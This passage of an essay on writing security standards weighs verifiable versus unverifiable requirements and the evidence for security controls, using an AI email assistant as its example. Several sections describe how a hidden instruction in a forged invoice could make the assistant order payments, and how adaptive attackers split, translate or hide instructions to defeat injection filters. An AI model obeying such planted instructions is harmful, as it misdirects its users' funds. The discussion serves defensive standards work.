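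Neither case depended on a technical standard, and courts don't have to treat every SHOULD as a legal duty. A company can argue that a recommendation didn't suit its circumstances, and the argument will be more convincing if it wrote down its reasons at the time. Provision 4-1 of ETSI's consumer-device standard requires manufacturers to record a justification for each recommendation that they don't fulfil or consider inapplicable. The record helps a careful manufacturer, but a claimant can attack it if the reasons are poor. The standard's explanatory text also states that manufacturers have a "duty of care" to people harmed by the lack of a programme for handling reported flaws. A claimant's lawyer can quote that sentence, even though a standards committee can't create such a duty.

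Insurers can give force to a recommendation by asking about it on an application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication. The company agreed to give up the policy. The applicant's duty is to answer truthfully, but a company that answers "no" may pay more or be refused cover.

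### Built in or switched on

A requirement also has to specify who must act. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) distinguishes "MUST implement" from "MUST use". The IETF requires those who design and build protocols to include strong security, but whoever deploys them, whether a person or an entire enterprise, can disable it. They may do so because their network is already well protected and the extra processing can slow it down.

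Schiller was strict with the builders because users can only switch on security features that have been built. Designers often said that their protocol was only for protected environments, but such protocols tended to end up on the open internet, and by then it was too late to add security.

The same division applies to AI. DSIT distinguishes Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from System Operators, who deploy it. One organisation can be both. The company with the email assistant arguably created a system when it connected the model to its mail and its bank, and so took on some of a Developer's duties.

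Many of the code's provisions concern only what Developers build or supply. Developers "shall" release hashes for model components, but a hash gives no protection unless someone checks it. The code also recommends that designers build in the capability for human oversight, but the company could still switch off its assistant's approval screen. To protect the company's money, a drafter would need a provision for each party, such as "The Developer shall provide a means of requiring approval for payments" and "The System Operator shall require approval for payments to new suppliers".

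The AI Act divides duties similarly for high-risk systems. Providers have to design the system so that people can oversee it, and deployers have to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Drafters can also specify a default. ETSI recommends that consumer devices that support automatic updates have them turned on from the start, and that users be able to disable or postpone them. Defaults suit controls that most people need but few will seek out. Users have to do even less under the password rule because it removes the universal default password. This matters because a survey cited by DCMS found that only one consumer in five checked for default passwords.

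### The cost of a mistaken SHALL

Suppose a committee requires every email assistant to have a prompt-injection filter, and attackers soon learn to get past the filters on the market. If the standard is voluntary, a company can stop claiming conformance and spend the money on tighter permissions instead. A supplier that has promised conformance in its contracts has to keep the filter until each customer agrees to a change. If the requirement has become law, every company in scope has to keep paying for the filter or risk a penalty until the law changes.

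Corrections also become slower. ETSI can revise a standard by its own procedure, and the current edition of its EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), appeared about four years after the 2020 edition. The UK regulations change only when ministers amend them with Parliament's agreement. A contract that cites an edition by date still cites it until the parties renegotiate.

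A government may catch a mistake before it becomes law, since it can leave parts of a standard out, as ministers did with ten of the 13 consumer-device guidelines. But a buyer who cites a whole standard in a contract binds the supplier to the weak requirements as well as the good ones. A committee therefore can't rely on someone else to remove a bad SHALL later.

Keeping a useful control optional also does harm. Manufacturers could lawfully keep selling products with universal default passwords in Britain for more than five years after the code's guidance against them was published. A committee that is unsure about a control can limit the damage by requiring developers to build it in and letting operators decide whether to use it. If the control turns out to be useless, the developer has wasted some work, but the operator can switch it off.

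## Requirements that can be tested and requirements that cannot

A customer gains little from a requirement if nobody can tell whether the supplier has met it. ISO and IEC allow drafters to include only requirements that can be verified objectively. Drafters cannot use phrases like "sufficiently strong", because whether a product meets them is a matter of opinion. They also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless they know of a reasonably quick test that can check it, and a manufacturer's guarantee does not replace that test.

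Without this rule, a claim of conformance would mean very little. If two competent assessors examined the same email assistant and only one found its protection "adequate", the company's conformance would depend on which assessor it hired.

The rule binds ISO and IEC committees but not ETSI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), the first edition of the drafting guide ISO/IEC 17007, gave similar advice to bodies outside that rulebook. It advised drafters to write requirements as results, with limits, tolerances and a method of checking them where relevant, and in enough detail for different assessors to reach comparable results. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced it in February 2026 and keeps comparability as one of its five principles. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the new edition unchanged, but it is still only guidance.

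Engineers who write specifications for aircraft and medical devices also hold that requirements should be verifiable. The International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (INCOSE, 2023) advises checking verifiability before any other quality of a requirement. One of its examples requires a flight display to show "relevant aircraft", which leaves the developer to decide which aircraft are relevant. The improved version requires the display to show each aircraft within 20 kilometres of the airfield.

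INCOSE asks only that a requirement be verifiable "to the approving authority's satisfaction". That works in a contract, where one customer decides whether to accept the product. A public standard has many users and no single approving authority, so its requirements have to be worded so that all users would agree on whether they have been met.

### Outcomes, controls and processes

An outcome requirement specifies a result but not how to achieve it, for example "The assistant shall obey no more than 1% of the hidden instructions in test set X." An assessor can run the test and count the failures, but the count doesn't measure how the assistant handles attacks outside the set.

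A control requirement specifies a measure. For instance, ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release hashes for the model components they supply to others. An assessor can recalculate a hash in seconds, but a match is not evidence that customers check the hashes or that the model has not been poisoned.

A process requirement specifies an activity, such as threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. An assessor can check that the activity took place by reading the records and questioning the team, but a team can complete it and still overlook an important attack.

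ISO/IEC prefer requirements that specify outcomes, though they warn that testing outcomes can be complicated, costly and slow. They usually omit requirements on how a manufacturer makes a product because testing the finished product is better. Pressure vessels are an exception because their manufacturing may need to be inspected. AI models are similar. Poisoning is so hard to detect in a finished model that records of how the developer obtained the training data may be some of the best evidence.

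In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) study the same choice in government regulation. They distinguish rules by whether they intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when its results appear. Rules that prescribe a technology suit firms that are similar enough for one solution to work everywhere, and rules that prescribe performance suit results that a regulator can measure. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a case for requiring firms to plan. In food safety, for example, US regulators require many processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits there and monitor them.

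AI security fits that description fairly well. A mail assistant and a fraud detector need different controls, and there is no simple way to measure resistance to attack. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) warned in *Performance-Based Regulation* that performance rules depend on the regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. That is a problem for any provision that simply requires a system to be secure.

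Rules that require planning can change outcomes as well as paperwork. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied US manufacturing plants in states that required them to plan how to reduce pollution. Their releases of toxic chemicals fell more than those of plants in other states, although the difference seemed to fade after about six years. The result may not carry over to threat modelling, because a factory that wastes less solvent can see that it buys less, while a company may never find out that it prevented an attack.

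### What "withstand adversarial attacks" requires

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 is written as an outcome requirement but has no measurable outcome. It requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. To test this, an assessor would need to know which attacks count, how often one may succeed, and who decides whether a system complies.

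ETSI define an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with inputs crafted to cause errors or unintended outcomes. This covers prompt injection, and ETSI also class data poisoning as an adversarial attack, but stealing weights from a server falls outside the definition. The definition sets no limit on the attacker's skill, budget, knowledge of the system or number of attempts. An assessor who pasted in ten well-known injections from the internet and one who hired specialists for a month could both say they had tested the provision. "Unexpected inputs" is even broader, and could include an ordinary invoice in Finnish.

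The provision contains no success rate either. If "withstand" means that no attack ever succeeds, probably no company with a useful email assistant can conform. INCOSE considers inherently unachievable requirements, such as 100% reliability, a waste of time at best. ETSI's committee presumably didn't intend that reading, since it acknowledged the remaining risk in provision 5.1.3-4. If "designed to withstand" means only that the developer tried, almost every developer conforms.

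Even a numerical limit would need careful wording. Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. By the same arithmetic, a system with a 1% failure rate will get through 100 test emails without a failure 37% of the time. An assessor needs about 300 emails without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that confidence applies only to emails of the kind tested.

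Someone also has to define what counts as withstanding an attack. If the assistant obeys the hidden line in the invoice but a payment limit stops the transfer, the model has failed but the company's money is safe. The provision covers AI systems, not models alone, so the company could reasonably argue that its system withstood the attack, while an assessor who tested only the model would record a failure.

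ETSI did not name an assessor, which is normal in drafting standards. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* sets out a neutrality principle, under which drafters leave open whether the supplier, the customer or an independent body does the checking. But neutrality only works if all of them would reach the same result from the wording. A developer would prefer an easy test of "withstand" and a customer a hard one, and neither could use the provision to reject the other's choice.

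### The guide and the conformance specification

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how a company might meet the provision. It recommends threat modelling during design, standardised controls against the threats found, and a record of each control with test cases to verify that it works. It also recommends monitoring and recovery plans, because organisations don't always prevent breaches. The suggested controls for a chatbot include input validation against prompt injection, and the threats to a fraud detector include poisoning and attempts to copy the model.

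This advice is sensible, but it replaces an outcome with a process. An assessor who follows the guide can check that a threat model exists and that every control has a test case. The guide contains no pass mark, so the company decides how hard its own tests are.

ETSI left assessment to another document, TS 104 216, which EN 304 223 describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, a month after ETSI published EN 304 223, the British government news site wired-gov reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. ETSI therefore made provision 5.1.2-2 mandatory for conformance before it had a finished method for assessing it.

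ETSI's TS 103 701, which sets out how to assess consumer devices against the earlier standard EN 303 645, is a precedent for such a document. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, says that the specification makes test results comparable. Some of the standard's requirements are easy to test, since an assessor can check, for example, whether two devices share a default password without considering the password's purpose.

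TS 104 216 faces a harder choice with 5.1.2-2. It could specify the set of attacks and the pass mark that the requirement lacks, but EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216 as informative, so a company could fail the test and still argue that it conforms to EN 304 223. Or it could have assessors check the threat model and the test records, as the implementation guide suggests, but a customer who reads "withstand adversarial attacks" would then expect more than the assessors had checked.

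ETSI has done some of the groundwork. KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from a research centre in Cyprus, includes a 2024 ETSI report on security testing of AI. The report covers two things an assessor of 5.1.2-2 needs: ways of deciding whether a result counts as a pass (test oracles) and criteria for deciding when testers have done enough.

### Three ways to rewrite the provision

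A drafter could rewrite 5.1.2-2 for the email assistant in any of these forms. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Form | Possible wording | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "When a tester sends each of the 500 emails in Annex A once, the assistant shall order a payment to an unapproved account in no more than five cases." | Anyone can run the test, and the developer can use any defence | It covers only those emails and only payments, and the committee has to justify the five and keep the annex current |
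| Control | "The System Operator shall configure its payment system to reject any order from the assistant to an account that an employee has not approved." | An assessor can inspect the setting and try a payment, and the limit holds however an attacker words the email | It doesn't stop the assistant from leaking confidential mail, and a company with a better method still has to use this one |
| Process | "The Developer shall list the ways in which outside text could make the assistant act, record a control for each, and test each control before release." | It suits almost any AI system and can uncover risks that the committee never considered | A company can conform with a poor list, easy tests or even failed tests |

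For the forged invoice, the control version is the best of the three. The payment system doesn't read the email, so the email's wording can't influence it. But the provision would be irrelevant to a chatbot that can't make payments, and EN 304 223 has to cover both kinds of system. A standard with such a wide scope can't list a specific control for every product.

The process version is easier to apply across products, and the drafter could strengthen it with a short clause saying that the Developer "shall not release the assistant until every control has passed its test". A failed test would then block release, although the Developer would still choose the tests. ISO/IEC have a partial remedy for overly rigid controls. Drafters who specify a material because they can't determine the performance they need should also allow any other material that has "proved to be equally suitable". A drafter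 could add similar words to the payment rule, but someone would then have to judge what counts as equal.

### If nobody can verify it, can it be a SHALL?

The case against unverifiable requirements is short:

1. A company that claims conformance has to meet every SHALL that applies to it.
2. A claim of conformance is useful only if someone other than the company can check it.
3. Nobody can check whether a company has met an unverifiable provision.
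4. One unverifiable SHALL therefore leaves the whole claim open to doubt, so the drafter should reword it or give it another level.

The statement about SHALL is true by definition. The claim about usefulness is more open to dispute, because a provision can influence people even if nobody checks it. A developer who reads 5.1.2-2 may think about attacks for the first time. Legislators also write duties that no laboratory can test, such as "reasonable care" or the "appropriate" cybersecurity in the EU's AI Act, but a court can hear witnesses, weigh the circumstances and give a binding ruling. An assessor with a checklist has none of those powers, and a company can't wait for a trial to learn whether it conforms, because it needs to know before it signs a contract.

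Some provisions are only partly verifiable. If an assistant pays the first forged invoice it receives, most assessors would agree that it failed to withstand an attack. They would have much more trouble agreeing that another assistant had passed. Assessors can therefore use provision 5.1.2-2 to identify a very bad system, but not to confirm a claim of conformance, which is a claim that the system passed.

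Even if the argument succeeds, the committee can keep the goal by putting it in the introduction, making it a recommendation, or writing requirements for the parts that assessors can check. The argument also doesn't justify a SHALL for every verifiable provision. An assessor can easily verify that a company prints its security policy on blue paper, but the color of the paper doesn't affect security.

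Critics of this approach object that it favours trivial controls over important ones. An assessor can count training certificates far more easily than detect dormant poisoning in a model. If a committee keeps only requirements that assessors can check, companies will spend their money on certificates. The worry is realistic, since DCMS chose its three rules for consumer devices partly because they were easy to test.

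Defenders can reply that the word "shall" doesn't make an important goal easier to achieve. Provision 5.1.2-2 doesn't show a company how to withstand every attack, and a careless company can claim conformance because the claim is hard to disprove. Some important controls are also easy to check, such as a limit on how much the assistant can pay. A committee should look for these before it settles for attendance lists.

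That reply is convincing for 5.1.2-2, because assessors can check substitutes for much of what the provision is meant to achieve. It is weaker for dormant poisoning, where no substitute gives an assessor much assurance. If a committee removed every requirement that cannot be tested, its standard would look complete but omit one of the main risks. The committee should at least name that risk and recommend what it can.

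### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test of a security defence may not stay informative for years, as a test of a table's strength does, because attackers look for the defence's weakest point. If a filter blocks all 500 test emails in a standard's annex, an attacker can still write the instruction in another language, split it between two messages or hide it in an attached image.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker may be able to buy the same filter, try thousands of variants on it in private and send the company only the one that works. A 99% success rate against the emails in the annex would then be almost irrelevant, because it measures the filter's average performance on emails chosen beforehand, while the attacker needs only one email to get through. Researchers have broken many published AI defences with adaptive attacks.

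A fixed test can also become less informative because developers prepare for it. Once the annex is public, a developer can train the filter on those emails, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Volkswagen cheated deliberately by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. US regulators found in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

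ETSI (2026) recognised part of the problem when it launched TS 104 008, a specification for automated and continuing conformity assessment. ETSI wrote that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient because AI systems change through updates, retraining and new data. Testing the assistant on the same 500 emails every night would show if an update had weakened it, but would not reveal a new kind of attack unless someone added it to the set. If someone did, a company might conform on Monday and fail on Tuesday without having changed anything.

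A committee could instead require a test by people who adapt their attacks as they go. For example, two specialists with full knowledge of the defences might have 40 hours to make the assistant send an unauthorised payment. This would show far more about how well the assistant would resist a real attacker, but another pair of specialists might succeed where the first pair had failed. In slides on security tests for radio equipment, ETSI (2021) reported its cybersecurity committee's view that legal certainty requires tests with a clear pass or fail and no subjective factors. By that standard, the 40-hour attack is unsuitable as a pass-or-fail test. A committee could still require the company to commission the attack and fix what the specialists find. An assessor can check that the company has done so from the specialists' report and a second attempt at the same attacks.

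## What counts as evidence that a security control works

A laboratory test can show that a filter stops 99 of 100 malicious emails, but the company that buys the filter wants to know whether the filter will reduce its losses. Evidence that a filter stops malicious emails is far easier to obtain, and people often present it as if it proved that the filter reduces losses.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It separates the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence, which can overlap. For security controls, the main kinds of evidence are proof or a known mechanism, attack tests, controlled trials, incident and insurance data, and expert agreement.

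### Proof and mechanism

Simple reasoning can show that some controls work, without a trial. SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, produces one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an accidentally damaged file will practically never have the same hash as the original. Against a deliberate attacker, the check also relies on the assumption that nobody can construct different files with the same hash. That assumption failed for MD5, an older algorithm. Researchers published pairs of different inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, exploited the weakness to pass as Microsoft software.

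A formal proof goes further than an explanation, because someone states a property of a program mathematically and a computer checks every step of the argument that the program has it. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

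The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. For 239 such tests, Claude proved that the program would finish normally on every input under 64 MB, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. Testing could not have shown this, because even a 100-byte file has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible contents.

Proof has become a realistic option for far more software. But these proofs apply to particular entry points, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library that satisfies them could still return a wrong answer, because they only rule out crashes. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets.

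The software that a proved program runs on can have bugs too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that a programmer fuzz-tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the runtime it depended on. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs take less work to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point still holds. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by it.

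If an email assistant can request payments, an engineer could try to prove that the payment system rejects every request to pay an account that is not on an approved list. A requirement that the assistant ignore malicious instructions is much harder to state precisely, since "pay this bill today" may be legitimate from a manager and fraudulent from a stranger.

### Attack tests

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for testing a control as attackers adapt, and even before then, the choice of attacks can make the result look better than it is. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) discusses an assessment of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic controls. The researchers who ran the assessment invented four companies and picked 200 real software vulnerabilities at random. The controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that could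 have affected the companies.

Woods and Seymour dispute that the controls are 98.5% effective. That figure depends on the assumption that companies install patches promptly, which many don't. It also comes from a random sample of vulnerabilities, whereas attackers choose the ones that give them the best return on their effort. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known vulnerabilities, and a control's value depends on how well it protects against those.

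### A controlled trial of phishing training

A randomised controlled trial assigns an intervention at random, so the groups that do and don't receive it should otherwise be alike. Such trials are rare in security, but researchers have run several on training people to resist phishing emails, which attackers send to trick them into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed one of the largest trials of phishing training. UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, randomly divided its employees into five groups of nearly 4,000. Each of the 19,789 people in the final data could receive one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either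 generic or adapted to the email. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, a statistically significant difference, but the wording of the email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8% for one about a new vacation policy. On the vacation email, the failure rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. In a company of 1,000 people, a 1.7-point reduction would mean 17 fewer clicks per email. An attacker might need only one click, and an email as effective as the one about vacation policy would still get about 300.

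The training reached few people. Employees saw it only if they clicked, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of those who saw the training formally completed it. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email. But completion wasn't randomly assigned, and conscientious employees may be both more likely to finish the training and less likely to click.

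Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between clicking and the time since an employee's last annual security course. This part of the study was not randomised. It compared employees trained recently with employees trained longer ago, so it could have missed a lasting benefit that they had all retained. The finding does count against the idea that an annual refresher makes people noticeably more careful in the following months.

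Earlier research on phishing training had been more encouraging, but much of it measured students' scores in a laboratory or lacked an untrained group. Without that comparison, a fall in click rates may only mean that the later emails were less convincing. Another large trial, by Lain and colleagues, followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often. In a smaller study, the same team found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again, so most of the benefit may come from being reminded.

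The San Diego result comes from one organisation and measures clicks on harmless emails, not break-ins. It is still much better evidence than most security controls have, and it concerns a control that the US health department recommends to every medium-sized and large healthcare organisation.

### Incident and insurance data

To find out whether controls reduce actual harm, Woods and Seymour looked for studies of real organisations facing real attackers. They found 18 studies: eleven from industry and seven from universities. None was a randomised trial, and most compared organisations that had a given security control with those that didn't.

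Installing security patches quickly did consistently well, and so did reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach), for example by closing unused network ports. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that "hardened" their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure was 2.92 for managing privileged accounts, 1.76 for security training and 1.56 for email filtering.

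Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, ranked last of the eleven controls in Marsh's data, at 1.44. But a Microsoft study of individual accounts found that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Both figures could be right, since a company may leave some accounts unprotected, and Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers than the average account holder. Marsh also tested each control separately, without allowing for other differences between firms.

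Such differences can easily mislead. In another study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help restore encrypted files, so companies with multi-factor authentication are probably better run and also keep better backups. Statisticians call this confounding, and it could inflate the apparent benefit of almost any control that careful companies adopt.

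Serious incidents are also rare. In a comparison of email systems, the insurer At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.12% across all its clients. At that rate, a trial would need about 39,000 companies with a control and 39,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the control halved claims. Insurers can assemble samples of that size more easily than universities, but they choose what to publish.

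Evidence is most plentiful for controls that are visible from the internet, partly because an outsider can scan a company's web server but not its internal access rules. Microsoft and Google supplied the account data on their own login products, and a company has little incentive to publish a study in which its product fails. Woods and Seymour find it somewhat reassuring that the top two measures are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell.

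They conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control at all, and that mandates for specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. If multi-factor authentication fails because companies apply it to only some accounts, a drafter could require it for all of them. But the data don't show that this requirement would work either, and many controls have been covered by only one or two studies.

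### Herley's argument about necessary controls

If the insurance data showed no difference between companies with and without an email filter, a supporter of the filter could still maintain that it improves security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues more generally that no observation can refute a claim of the form "you need control X to be secure".

Herley argues that no observation can disprove the claim that a security control is necessary. Only a secure system without the control would disprove it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. A breach shows that a system was insecure, but a year without one doesn't show that it is secure, because a breach may come later. Herley used the same six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice that passwords must be longer, since someone might guess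 his tomorrow.

The opposite claim, that a control is sufficient, puts X inside S. One breached system that had the control refutes it.

Formal proof doesn't remove the asymmetry, because a proof of security rests on assumptions about what attackers can and can't do. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake, as happened with MD5. But nothing will expose the mistake of assuming that attackers can do something they can't, so users will keep paying for protection they don't need.

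A drafter might instead make the weaker claim that the control "improves" security, but a finding of no difference can be explained away in several ways. The control may be a second line of defence that matters only when the first fails. Attackers may have found an easier route for the time being, or the attack may be too rare to show up in the sample. Each explanation is sometimes correct, so a failure to find a benefit rarely persuades anyone to drop a control.

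Herley concludes that security advice accumulates because a new attack can justify adding a measure, but nothing justifies removing one. There is also no sound way to rank the existing measures. The resulting advice can be impossible to follow. Someone who gives each of 100 accounts a random 40-bit password has to memorise 4,000 bits, plus about 525 to match passwords to accounts, which is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

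In Herley's view, calling a measure a "best practice" or a recommendation only replaces an untestable claim with no claim at all. A SHOULD needs justification as much as a SHALL does.

His remedy is to state the conditions in which a control ought to make a visible difference. For the email assistant, a committee could predict that companies with a payment limit will lose less money to forged invoices within a year than companies that also receive them but have no limit. The prediction would be wrong if the companies with a limit lost as much or more.

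A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree and that Herley's abstract treats it as all or nothing. Herley's paper does address degrees of security, but the same difficulty arises there unless someone specifies how a higher degree of security would show up in outcomes.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more constructive. It draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims can improve as science and mathematics do, with each counterexample leading to a better claim. This describes well how people repair defences after an attack. But an attack is a counterexample to the claim that a defence is sufficient, which Herley already accepts as testable, and it can't show that a control was unnecessary.

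A drafter could also answer that a SHALL doesn't have to rest on a claim of necessity. A committee can require one good method among several because it is cheap or because everyone has to use the same one, as with published hashes. This defence is legitimate, but it depends on costs and benefits, so the committee needs an estimate of how much the control helps. Herley's argument also doesn't show that any particular control is useless, only that people may have no way of finding out whether it is.

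### Expert agreement and the case of password expiry

When data are scarce, committees ask experts. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. A vote in a standards committee doesn't necessarily meet that definition. Experts are most reliable when they regularly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Security experts seldom get that feedback. Herley cites a survey of 231 of them that found great variation in how important they considered common advice for users.

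Experts widely agreed for decades that people should change their passwords regularly. A 1985 guideline from the US Department of Defense gave the probability that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime as P = L × R / S, where L is the lifetime, R is the number of guesses per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Halving the lifetime therefore halves the probability.

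The formula is correct for a single password, but users care about the whole time they have an account. Suppose an attacker can try 1% of all possible passwords in a year. A random password that never changes has a 1% chance of being guessed in that year. If the user picks a new random one every month, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.01/12)¹², or about 0.995%. Expiry therefore hardly reduces the chance of a correct guess. It mainly helps by locking out an attacker who already has the password, and that works only if the new password is hard to derive from the old one.

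For a long time, hardly anybody checked whether password rules improved security. Herley could find no organisation that supported its rules with evidence of better outcomes. NIST's early guideline derived some rules from assumptions that it described as having no empirical basis. Bill Burr, who wrote NIST's advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had asked to study real passwords from NIST's network, but the administrators refused.

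People then justified the practice by pointing to its use. In 2016 Lorrie Cranor, chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked colleagues why the agency was telling the public to change passwords. They replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days, according to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*.

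By then the best evidence was six years old. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, obtained successive passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their password every three months. They wrote a program that started from a user's old password and tried likely changes, such as raising a number at the end by one. An attacker with a stolen password file, testing guesses on their own computer, could use the program to find 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each. An attacker guessing at the login page could break into 17% of accounts within five attempts.

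This is the kind of test Herley recommends, because it specifies when expiry should help (when the attacker has the old password) and measures whether it does. Five guesses failed on 83% of accounts, so expiry did lock out many attackers, and the result is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. The case against expiry also depends on people's tendency to choose weak or predictable passwords when they expect to replace them soon.

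In 2017 NIST reversed its advice on routine password changes. Under *NIST SP 800-63B, Section 5.1.1.2 Memorized Secret Verifiers*, services "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes but "SHALL" force a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised. NIST's FAQ on *NIST Special Publication 800-63* explains that routine changes give a false sense of security because attackers can apply the same common transformations to old passwords that users do. The 2025 edition, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, changed the "SHOULD NOT" on periodic changes to "SHALL NOT".

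NIST's SHOULD NOT on password expiry came seven years after the North Carolina study, and its SHALL NOT came 15 years after the study. Many organisations were slower. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still believed it recommended expiry. Version 4.0 of the payment-card industry's security standard, published in 2022, required a change every 90 days where a password was the only login factor, unless the company continuously analysed the security of its accounts.

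Password expiry is a partial exception to Herley's rule that nothing can justify dropping a security measure. Researchers made the case against expiry by testing how it is supposed to protect accounts, so they didn't have to show that any account was secure.

### How medicine rates its evidence

Doctors also have to give advice based on imperfect evidence. Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group began developing in 2000. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

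Panels rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome separately as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Five factors can then lower the rating, and three can raise it, mostly for observational studies.

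| Factor | Effect on certainty | What it could look like in security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | Companies that adopt a control are also better run in other ways |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Multi-factor authentication does superbly in one study and comes last in another |
| Indirectness | Lowers | Researchers count clicks on simulated emails, but the company cares about break-ins |
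| Imprecision | Lowers | The sample contains too few incidents to tell a useful control from a useless one |
| Publication bias | Lowers | Vendors publish only the studies in which their products work |
| Large effect | Raises | A 99% reduction is hard to explain by differences between users alone |
| Dose-response relationship | Raises | Claims fall steadily the faster companies install patches |
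| Remaining confounding would hide the effect | Raises | Banks with a control suffer fewer incidents than other firms, although attackers target banks more |

A panel can be highly certain that a control has only a small benefit. For example, the San Diego trial could make a panel quite certain that this form of phishing training reduces clicks only slightly. The panel would be less certain about the training's effect on break-ins, and even less certain about whether AI security training protects an email assistant.

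A GRADE recommendation is either strong or conditional (also called weak). Besides the certainty of the evidence, a panel considers the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and the cost. A well-proven drug with unpleasant side effects may get only a conditional recommendation, because informed patients would reasonably make different choices about taking it. Low certainty also normally leads to a conditional recommendation, although GRADE allows exceptions. A standards committee could likewise separate the quality of evidence from the strength of a requirement by recording how good the evidence for a control is before debating whether to use SHALL, SHOULD or MAY.

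GRADE's ratings don't transfer easily to security controls. The system was built for treatments whose effects people learn by observing patients, and it has no natural place for a mathematical proof. A panel that applied it mechanically would rate the evidence for a hash check as poor because no trials had tested it. Treatments are also more uniform than security controls. Woods and Seymour point out that every participant in a vaccine trial receives a consistent dose, while "multi-factor authentication" may mean a daily check on every account in one company and an occasional check on a few administrators in another.

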